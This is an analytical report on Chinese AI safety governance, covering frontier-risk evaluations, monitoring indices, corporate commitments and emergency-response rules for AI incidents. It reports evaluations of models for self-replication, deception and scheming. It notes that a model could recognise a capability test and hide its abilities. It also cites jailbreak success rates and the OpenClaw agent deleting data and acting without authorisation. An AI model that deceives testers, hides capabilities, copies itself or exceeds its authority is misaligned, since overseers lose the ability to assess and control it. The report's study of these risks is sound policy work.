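Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, citing Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. It adds that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump told the same summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed care. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) records that he then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position rules out much of what China wants from the UN, though not an exchange between two governments.

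The main reported result was an agreement on military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this is one side's oral description, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when a machine recommends it. Neither government has described a way to check compliance.

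The dialogue itself has made less visible progress. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe talks between the presidents and their delegations but mention no separate session where specialists compared tests or procedures. Competition also continued. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

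China gains from the dialogue even if the talks produce little. It meets the United States as an equal AI power and can tell other countries that it sought cooperation. Critics may reasonably call this prestige. The incident channel would still be useful to both countries, and it is the easiest part of the plan to check because officials could name the offices at each end and test it. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

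## How far practice matches the stated concern about catastrophe

Chinese leaders and scientists now warn regularly about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, but observers disagree about whether the warnings change what developers do. A developer that acted on them would test each new model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if the results were bad enough. It would also publish the results so that outsiders could judge how careful it was.

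### Two accounts of one conference

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, analysts at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and came away with different impressions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which they wrote with colleagues, Graylin writes that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. He says they follow the government's rules, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information.

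Graylin's account fits the incentives, since a company that passes China's content tests has met its legal duty. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). According to ChinAI, she said they depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Chips are also scarce, and several people told Graylin that laboratories with too little computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing, although they were also arguing against American export controls.

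Triolo describes a safety community that has matured quickly. Several bodies share the work, so he now thinks foreign observers were wrong to ask where China's AI safety institute was. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tests, while Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for. Some warnings come from people with access to the leadership. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* records that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that self-improving AI could escape control. A supporter of Triolo's view can argue that companies are simply the last to change, after scientists have raised the alarm and institutes have built the tests.

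Graylin writes mainly about companies and Triolo mainly about research institutes, so both can be right. The dispute then depends on whether the institutes' work influences the companies. Triolo himself sees little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision.

### Yellow lines and red lines

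The institutes' most developed proposal is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 for developers to adopt voluntarily. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see it as a move beyond content moderation towards addressing catastrophic risk.

The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A red line marks an outcome that society cannot accept. A yellow line is an early warning, which testers define with a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already proposed the yellow line to complement policies such as those of the American developer Anthropic. Under that proposal, models below the line need only basic testing, and more capable ones need stricter safeguards.

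To build a scenario, testers consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. The test results then put the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the developer may release the model normally and should keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control how it releases the model.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

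Testing should continue throughout a model's life. Before training, developers can estimate its abilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. They then test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

One red line for biology concerns "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Suppose someone with some scientific training wants to cause an outbreak and has downloaded an open model. Books and articles may supply much of the theory, but laboratory work often fails for reasons that a beginner can't see. A model that could spot the mistake, as an experienced colleague could, would remove one of the main obstacles.

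The laboratory therefore tested whether models could give practical help, as well as what they knew. In one exercise, models had to find errors in biological laboratory procedures. Another tested their knowledge of biological hazards, their reasoning about those hazards, and whether they refused inappropriate requests. The framework also recommends published tests such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers research tasks.

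A model that performed well and rarely refused would be a candidate for the yellow zone. Its developer might add filters, remove sensitive material from the training data, or offer the model only to customers whose identity it had checked. If further study showed that the model gave a user a realistic way to cause an outbreak, the developer should stop.

The hard part is judging danger from a test score. A model may answer written questions well and still be little help to a beginner doing laboratory work. Researchers could study this by having volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how they do. The laboratory's own results show that written tests alone leave considerable doubt.

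Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Nine were American, eight Chinese and one French.

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research and development outside human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
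| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, so these tests gave no developer a reason to follow the rule on suspension. The laboratory did find that newer models scored gradually lower on safety for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. The Chinese models it tested came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, not its own InternLM family. Triolo points out that the laboratory develops frontier models and may also judge its competitors. It could easily show that it applies the same standard to itself by publishing results for InternLM.

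According to AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety research group, the project has since issued an incremental update, F1.5, and recommends periodic re-evaluation. But the framework provides no penalty if a company releases a model that crosses the yellow line.

### Concordia's monitoring results

A single round of tests soon goes out of date, so Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models over time. The first edition, in late 2025, covered models from 15 developers and gave each model a risk index in four fields: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that over one year the highest index on record rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

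These figures describe the worst model so far, so they can never fall, and one careless developer can raise them while the others improve. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low on the index in all four fields, even though they were among the most capable models, so the index must reflect more than ability. The index for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and later declined, which suggests that Chinese developers can reduce these risks when they work on them.

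According to AI Safety in China, Concordia reported by the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This fits Graylin's account of company priorities. A chatbot that helps a criminal embarrasses its maker and may draw regulators' attention, whereas a model's tendency to deceive testers can go unnoticed for a long time.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. Its main finding was that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If the scale was unchanged, the increase is much larger than those of 2025. But a new version may also bring harder tests or different scoring, so the increase may not be entirely due to changes in the models. The index also doesn't measure probability, so a model with three times the score is not necessarily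 three times as likely to hurt someone. The result is still a serious warning, and it suggests that the 2025 finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

### What CAICT tested, and what it left out

CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, is closer to government than either the Shanghai laboratory or Concordia. In July 2025 it released results for 15 open-source models that write code. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high-risk, nine medium and three low, and put one in its mildest category, "controllable".

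AI Safety in China gives the results behind these ratings. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, and they resisted 53.7 percent of requests for malicious changes to existing code.

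A few months later, PACEbench, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners, gave more reassuring results. It had seven frontier models attack simulated computer networks. The models managed some simple attacks on a single weakness, did much worse against several connected machines, and never got past a real defence such as a web firewall. The two findings are compatible, because CAICT tested whether a model would write harmful code and PACEbench tested whether it could carry out an attack. CAICT's result is more worrying for a clinic with old software and no security staff, since attacking such a clinic may take little skill.

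The range of risks covered by CAICT's wider testing programme has grown and shrunk. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. During 2025, CAICT published results only on coding security and hallucinations, and all 15 models in the hallucination test invented facts more than 10 percent of the time, according to ChinAI. In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of the benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would run the rest.

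For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. The tests range from the safety of coding models and AI smartphones to how independently AI can write software. A company that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT has also usually withheld the names of the models it tests, so a business choosing a coding model can learn that two in a group of 15 were high-risk without learning which ones.

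In early results from 2026, AI agents that run on a user's own device seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that had prepared for content tests. CAICT has observed that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more attention to frontier risks. Because CAICT is a state think tank, its observation is better evidence for Graylin's view than a foreign critic's complaint would be.

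Government testing may become less voluntary. On 18 May 2026 CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team, announced a programme of AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of several agencies, including the CAC. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) classes it as a testing requirement for AI development that is still under deliberation. China's compulsory tests are weakest on dangerous capabilities, and the programme would measure one if it checks whether a model can attack other people's systems. Tests of whether attackers can hijack a model would instead protect the model's users.

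### What companies have promised and published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies promised to assess models before public release, set up procedures for dealing with vulnerabilities and other risks, and keep testing models after release, including red-teaming and checks on alignment.

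An updated version of the commitments appeared in July 2025, at a World AI Conference session that the China AI Safety and Development Association convened. Five companies that had not signed the previous December joined. Under the new text, signatories should assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents.

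Critics can quote these promises when a company releases a model without testing it. But the promises are loose enough for a company to keep with very little work. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote don't say which weapons a test should cover or what result should delay a release. A company could test its model with a few hundred questions about fraud, take no action on the results, and truthfully report that it had assessed the model.

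A frontier safety policy requires more, because the developer must say in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. They include South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no company from mainland China. The list includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, so it may miss later adopters. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make frontier safety policies compulsory.

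Published test results are also scarce. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a detailed entry for a developer covers biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological abilities. It explains how testers tried to bring out everything the model could do, and how human experts performed on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues name one Chinese company, DeepSeek, that has reportedly tested its own models for frontier risks. It examined self-replication and cyber offence but did not publish the results. The fullest public results from China come from the Shanghai laboratory's tests of other developers' models.

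DeepSeek received a failing grade in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but so did xAI in the United States and Mistral in France, and the institute concludes that weak safety is a global problem. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public documents and a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the survey. This method lowers scores for secrecy as well as carelessness, so DeepSeek's private tests would have earned it little credit. The institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk. Even so, protection against losing control of AI was the weakest category across the industry, which suggests that the gap between words and practice is not unique to China.

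The best evidence that some Chinese companies are changing comes from the second half of 2026. Z.ai claimed that its new open model, GLM-5.3, approached the leading models in cyber ability, and said it would delay the public release of the weights, the trained parameters others need to run the model themselves. Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, called the delay notable. In October, AI Safety in China reported curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi model and a new safety department at ByteDance.

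A company that delays loses users and attention, so a delay is more convincing than a signed pledge. But the examples are few and recent, and two of them concern cyberattacks, a danger that American AI agents had just made obvious by breaking into outside systems. Commercial caution could explain the examples just as well as Xi's speeches or Yao's warnings could. Comparable steps against biological misuse or loss of control would be stronger evidence that the official concern about catastrophe has influenced the companies.

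On balance, the statements have more clearly changed what Chinese institutes study than how Chinese companies behave. Graylin's description still fits the typical developer better, although he may be underestimating how quickly the leading ones are acting on cyber risk.

### Limits on public criticism

All this evidence comes from a country where people can't freely criticise the state's plans for AI. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) reports that censors have removed articles in which writers called for access to foreign AI tools, asked whether China is becoming an isolated "AI island", or warned that AI will lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned about a national internet identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social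 media account.

Chinese newspapers and internet users can discuss other complaints, such as fraud and lost jobs, especially when they present the subject as responsible governance. When a Chinese court ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken his job, the case was widely discussed. Warnings about catastrophe are probably tolerated too, because Xi himself has called for safeguards against loss of control. A professor who says that superintelligence could kill everyone is criticising no official, and so takes much less risk than one who said that a particular ministry had approved a dangerous model would.

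Chinese experts who think the state's own AI programmes are reckless have good reason to keep quiet, so published views can't show how many of them there are.

Silence about AI's risks is equally hard to interpret. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. Many Chinese users may find AI useful, as Wang accepts, but they also hear less criticism of it. Company founders are also cautious about what they say in public. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews, and Chinese entrepreneurs remember that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. The fact that Liang seldom talks about catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence of whether he worries about it.

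Censorship also affects the evidence on company behaviour because, as Wang describes, the Chinese government has dismantled the independent organisations that might expose what a company hides. If DeepSeek found something alarming in its private tests, the public would probably learn of it only if the company or the government chose to disclose it.

China's preference for open models partly makes up for this. Anyone abroad can download a Qwen or DeepSeek model and test it without permission from the company or the CAC. Testers can learn what the model does, but not what its developer knew before releasing it.

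## AI incidents in the national emergency system

If a developer doesn't report an alarming test result, officials may not learn of the danger until something goes wrong. China built an elaborate system for handling emergencies after SARS, and since 2025 officials have begun to include AI in it. These shared institutions are the strongest link between China's epidemics and its oversight of AI.

### The system China built after SARS

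Before 2003, each ministry mostly handled its own kind of disaster. SARS exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Hospitals in Guangdong noticed the outbreak first, but it soon concerned airports, schools, the police and foreign governments, and officials were slow to share what they knew. The State Council issued regulations on public health emergencies in May 2003 and then began to build a system for all kinds of emergencies.

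Chinese officials call the result 一案三制, "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" stands for a whole family of emergency plans, which governments from Beijing down to the counties write in advance. The three systems are:

- a structure of command, which settles who leads
- working procedures for passing on information, issuing warnings and moving people and supplies
- laws, which give officials their powers and duties.

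The State Council issued the first national master plan for emergencies in January 2006. The Emergency Response Law, passed in 2007 and revised in 2024, divides the handling of an emergency into four phases.

1. Prevention and preparedness: health officials write plans, train staff and store medicines before anyone falls ill.
2. Monitoring and early warning: hospitals report unusual cases, and the government warns the public.
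3. Response and rescue: doctors treat patients, and officials isolate the sick or close public places.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: the government helps victims, reopens what it closed and investigates what went wrong.

"Emergency response" has a wider meaning in Chinese law than in everyday English. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Kodama 2025) notes that the law also covers how the government should prevent emergencies and watch for them. Xi's call for an emergency response system for AI can therefore include work that engineers do long before an accident.

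Adding AI to the emergency system was a smaller step than it may seem from abroad, because officials had already extended the system to digital dangers. The industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data-security incidents lists the Emergency Response Law first among its legal bases. It sorts incidents into four grades, from "ordinary" to "especially grave", the same grades the national plan uses for floods and epidemics.

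### What the 2025 plan requires

On 25 February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council published a new version of the National Emergency Response Plan, the first in nearly 20 years. Peking University's *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力* (2025), a newsletter on city government, stresses the plan's high rank as a joint Party and government document.

The text that Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed mentions AI once, in a passage on monitoring. Under that passage, localities and departments should improve their monitoring networks and watch more than twenty listed subjects. These include weather, earthquakes, forests, infectious diseases, plant pests and food safety, and the list ends with unusual financial movements, "network data security" and "artificial intelligence security". Officials should also share what they learn about these subjects, look for early signs of an emergency, and propose warnings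 and countermeasures.

This requires officials to monitor AI, but it does not limit model capabilities, designate a body to lead the response when AI causes harm, or require developers to test their models.

The plan's definition of an emergency also never names AI. It has four categories: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents such as terrorism, protests and financial crises. Cybersecurity, data-security and information-security incidents count as accidents. The text doesn't support Kodama's claim that the plan put AI incidents "in the same category as earthquakes and infectious disease epidemics", because earthquakes and epidemics are in different categories and neither category names AI.

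Officials would probably classify an AI incident by its effects. If criminals used a model to shut down a water company, officials could treat the attack as a cybersecurity incident, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office (the CAC under its Party name) would coordinate the response. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the National Health Commission would lead the medical response. This approach is sensible once people are ill, because doctors treat an infection in much the same way whether or not AI was involved. It works less well for early warning, because health officials are unlikely to notice that a chatbot has started to give useful laboratory advice, and internet regulators may not know which advice is dangerous. The drafters recognise that different kinds of emergency can overlap and trigger each other, but they assign nobody to watch for disease risks from AI.

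Some general provisions apply to AI companies. Any organisation involved in an emergency must act at once to contain it and report truthfully to the local authorities. Two other rules don't mention AI but would suit an AI catastrophe well. Officials must immediately report any incident that could grow into one of the two highest grades, however minor it is now. They should also raise the level of response decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. If an AI agent copied itself onto three servers without permission, the damage so far might be trivial, but these rules would let officials respond to what could happen next.

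The measures that the plan allows after a warning fit AI less well. Officials can move people, close public places, suspend work and seal off areas, all of which suit a danger in a particular place. To stop a model, they would have to block access to it, cancel its passwords or switch off computers, and copies of an open model might still be running abroad. The plan also permits "other" protective measures but leaves the details to more specialised plans.

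The published text mentions neither SARS nor COVID-19, so it doesn't show that memories of an epidemic led the drafters to add AI.

### TC260's guide for generative AI

TC260 has written the most detailed instructions for AI incidents. It circulated a draft in December 2024, allowed two weeks for comments and adopted the final guide on 15 September 2025, the day it released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the committee wrote the guide to help carry out the Interim Measures of 2023. The guide applies to companies that provide generative AI services and to the departments that handle incidents.

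The guide is a technical document and sets no penalties. In the handbook chapter *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, warn that companies that breach AI-specific duties can still face penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains that the committee took the categories from GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard on cybersecurity incidents in general. The standard's categories are malicious programs, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, improper operation, hidden hazards, abnormal behaviour,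 force majeure and "other".

The standard has no separate category for loss of control. An agent that kept running after being told to stop might count as "abnormal behaviour", but the standard uses that heading for unusual network access and traffic. A duty officer could record the case under "other", which would make it harder for regulators to notice the same problem at several companies.

Each incident also receives one of four severity levels, based on how important the affected services and data are, how much the business loses and how much society suffers. Providers have duties in each phase.

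| Phase | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Write plans for each kind and level of incident, form a response team, train staff, hold drills, keep lists of risky keywords and protect its data and systems |
| Monitoring and early warning | Decide what to watch, analyse the data, set up automatic alerts and monitor what users type and what the model answers |
| Response | Judge how serious the incident is, start the right plan, investigate, report, repair the service and test it |
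| Review and improvement | Evaluate how the team performed, run simulations and record the lessons |

The phases in TC260's guide closely follow those of the Emergency Response Law, and Zhang and colleagues treat the guide as an application of the law's framework, but the last phase, recovery, differs. After a flood or an epidemic, recovery includes compensation, medical or psychological help for victims, and rebuilding. In the guide, it mainly means that the company learns from what happened, so a user harmed by a chatbot would have to look for help elsewhere.

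TC260's guide also draws on information security. For the preparation phase, it refers companies to GB/T 20985.1-2017, the Chinese version of an international standard on managing information-security incidents. Computer security teams in many countries follow the same steps of preparing, detecting, responding and reviewing, and most do so without drawing on the experience of SARS. The national plan is therefore better evidence than the guide of a link between epidemics and AI oversight.

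### How an incident reaches the authorities

Yin and colleagues give one threshold for when a provider should report immediately: third-level incidents that occur five times within 24 hours and affect more than 10,000 users. Suppose, for example, that attackers tamper with a drug database that the Hangzhou company's health chatbot consults, and the company places each of the following (invented) incidents on the third level.

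| Time | Incident | New users affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Wrong doses for a painkiller | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Monday, 14:00 | Wrong doses for an antibiotic | 1,900 | 4,500 |
| Monday, 20:00 | The chatbot reveals other users' questions | 3,100 | 7,600 |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | Wrong doses for a heart drug | 1,400 | 9,000 |
| Tuesday, 07:30 | The chatbot reveals users' names | 1,700 | 10,700 |

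The company reaches the threshold at 07:30 on Tuesday, when it has had five incidents in 22.5 hours and the number of users passes 10,000. If the last incident had happened at 09:30, the five would not have fallen within 24 hours, and the company would have stayed below the threshold even though just as many people were affected.

Digital Policy Alert describes a simpler rule, under which providers report incidents of "Level 3 and above" immediately and less serious ones routinely. On that reading, the company should report at 09:00 on Monday, before the other four incidents affect another 8,100 people.

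It is also unclear how severe a third-level incident is. Level one is the most severe in the national plan, so a third-level incident would be the second mildest if TC260 numbers its levels the same way. Yin and colleagues translate the third level as "severe", but the December 2024 draft used that word for the second-highest level, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The rule about five incidents may be an additional one that gives repeated problems higher priority, so a cautious company would report after the first incident.

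Companies must also follow the national rules on cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025, which Li, Huang and Zhao (2026) describe in *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？*, an article from the law firm Han Kun. A company has four hours to make its first report of any incident in the top three of four grades, and financial companies may have only one hour. If someone broke into its computers illegally, the company must also tell the local police within 24 hours.

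These deadlines are short by foreign standards. Zhang and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days when an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. California allows developers 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law will allow 72 hours for safety incidents.

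The threshold of 10,000 users is also low. Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists examples of the highest grade of incident under the national cybersecurity rules, which include disruption to transport or utilities for more than 10 million people and leaks of personal information about at least 100 million. TC260's threshold, as Yin and colleagues describe it, would bring much smaller problems to the authorities' attention.

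Counts of incidents and users, like pass rates in tests before launch, don't reflect how much harm a single answer could cause. An answer that helped a terrorist spread a pathogen would count as one incident with one affected user. The company would report it promptly only if its staff recognised the answer as dangerous and graded the incident by the harm it could cause. Keyword lists would help them find the conversation, but they would need a biologist to judge how dangerous the answer was.

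### OpenClaw and early warning

The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 gave Chinese authorities a real case in which to practise the second phase. Employees of technology companies and local governments were soon using the agent. In February the industry ministry warned of its "blurred trust boundaries" through the National Vulnerability Database. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ministry was concerned because OpenClaw works continuously, makes its own decisions and can call on outside tools. A misleading instruction, a bad setting or a hostile takeover could therefore make it take unauthorised actions.

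CNCERT followed in March with a more concrete warning that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data". Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The AI Industry Alliance, the body behind the companies' safety commitments, told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour in real time and to be ready to shut the agent down and trace what it had done.

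The authorities quickly noticed a spreading hazard, explained it to the public, and limited exposure where they had the most control, a sequence that resembles public health practice. They also addressed a risk that China's content tests hardly cover, since an agent can delete a factory's production data without generating any prohibited text.

The warning came before a major accident, but after OpenClaw had already spread widely. Because the agent is open source, people could install it without waiting for a Chinese company to file it with the CAC. Its faults were also fairly easy to find, because users could see that their files were gone and engineers could reproduce the problem. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon, however, isn't visible until someone tests for it or uses it.

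The warnings also came from bodies that already dealt with software vulnerabilities. These warnings are good evidence that China's cybersecurity agencies can respond to a risky agent, but not that adding AI to the national plan changed anything. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it did. They note that the incidents fell well short of a catastrophic loss of control, and that the official reaction resembled parts of the emergency framework they want to extend.

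### Safeguards promised in advance

That extension is the subject of their paper. Zhang, Kodama and four co-authors presented a first version, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk* (2025), at a workshop and published a revised one in June 2026. They argue that China has a sound framework for emergencies but lacks technical methods for applying its first two phases to the most serious AI risks. They compare these methods to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes, which help once a building is burning.

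They propose requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which no company in mainland China was known to have published. These policies are advance commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". For example, a developer might promise that if a model can copy itself to another computer and keep running without help, engineers will test it only on isolated machines and inform the government.

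Writing the policy is part of the first phase, prevention and preparedness, and testing each model against the thresholds is part of the second, monitoring and early warning. When a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the company already has a planned response. Its managers don't have to devise one under pressure, when a delay would cost money and the evidence may still be disputed.

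Zhang and colleagues also suggest measures for each phase that go beyond a single company's policy.

| Phase | Examples of what they propose |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Companies share information about threats and open direct channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Testers measure how much a model helps people compared with other tools, and data centres look for signs of AI copying itself |
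| Response and rescue | Companies suspend access to a dangerous model, inside the company as well as for the public |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Companies investigate without assigning blame, update their policies and rehearse past incidents |

Investigations without blame may be the hardest of these to carry over to China. They work because engineers who admit a mistake don't expect punishment. But under the national plan, the findings of an official investigation into an especially grave emergency are also the basis for holding people responsible.

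Zhang and colleagues would use the existing approval process for public chatbots to require frontier safety policies. They would add such a policy to the documents a company must keep, and dangerous-capability tests to the assessment of its model. They suggest the government could require the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. In a technical document of February 2024, TC260 had already told developers to pay attention to the long-term possibility of AI copying itself, writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but none of these became a heading among the 31 risks in the later national standard.

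This plan needs no new agency because the CAC can already delay a product. Voluntary promises have also worked badly. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI signed international commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and promised to publish safety frameworks, but none of them had done so by the time of the paper. Zhang and colleagues count eight such failures among the twenty signatories, most of them by non-Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which Zhang and colleagues see as another reason to put such duties into law.

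The proposal would also carry over the exemption for models that a company uses only internally. A developer could train a very capable model, give it access to the company's computers and have an incident months before applying for approval. Chinese regulators would therefore need to apply the duty from the start of training, or at least from the first internal use of such a model.

Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to China's earthquake detection network. Seismometers measure shaking directly, but a capability test can give a false result if the model recognises it and hides its ability. The researchers accept that their method depends on good tests and sensible thresholds, and that it may miss dangers nobody has foreseen. They add that companies that audit themselves may report too little, and that government rules may become too rigid. Even so, deciding on safeguards beforehand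 is better than leaving the decision to a company that is about to launch a product.

### How much the wording proves

Zhang and colleagues support their proposal by arguing that listing AI beside earthquakes and infectious diseases "indicates that Chinese authorities are seriously considering *catastrophic* AI risks". They count an event as catastrophic if it causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This is a much lower bar than human extinction, and a cyberattack on a power grid using tools not far beyond today's could meet it.

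The document's rank supports their reading. The leadership had not replaced the national plan for nearly two decades, and someone decided to include AI in the new one. The plan also directs officials to consider worst and extreme cases. Official and semi-official bodies have discussed catastrophe elsewhere, too. According to AI Safety in China, experts used the World Internet Conference to propose emergency procedures that include suspending risky experiments.

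The list itself is weaker evidence. It covers anything that might give early signs of an emergency, including traffic and plant pests. AI is listed next to data security, which suggests the drafters may have been thinking of leaks, fraud and hacking at least as much as mass death. They could also have added AI without estimating how many people it might kill, simply because the Politburo and the Third Plenum had started to mention it among public dangers.

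TC260's guide suggests a concern with the more ordinary dangers. Its categories come from cybersecurity, its preparations include keyword lists, and, according to one account, its reporting threshold is based on the number of incidents and users. The consultancy Trivium China headlined its report on the guide *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), though it acknowledged that the guide also covers misinformation and cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that TC260 wrote the guide to carry out rules for public chatbots, so its narrow focus reflects the scope of those rules and not everything officials fear.

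The State Council's plan to modernise the emergency system between 2026 and 2030, published in June 2026, offers little further support. Xinhua's English summary, *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026), covers workplace safety and natural disasters but doesn't mention AI as a risk. The summary is short and gives no details of the plan's 17 key projects, so it may have left out AI risks that the plan covers. If the plan itself omits them, the reason could be the division of responsibilities under the 2025 plan, which assigns cybersecurity incidents to the CAC's Party office, and industrial accidents and natural disasters to the Ministry of Emergency Management.

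The summary does promise "smart" emergency management, which means governing with AI. The ministry already uses a model called Jiu'an to improve workplace safety and disaster response. Jiang (2025) reports in *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* that Wei Pingyan, a ministry official, called it the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters. Using AI to fight floods doesn't prepare the ministry for an emergency that AI causes, and if Jiu'an gave bad advice during a flood, the ministry could face both kinds of emergency at once.

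The wording of the 2025 plan is good evidence that China's leaders regard AI as a possible source of public emergencies, but it gives little indication of how severe they expect those emergencies to be. A specialised national plan for AI incidents would be better evidence of their expectations, especially if it named a lead agency and authorised it to stop a model before anyone had been hurt.

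## COVID read as proof that state and companies can govern together

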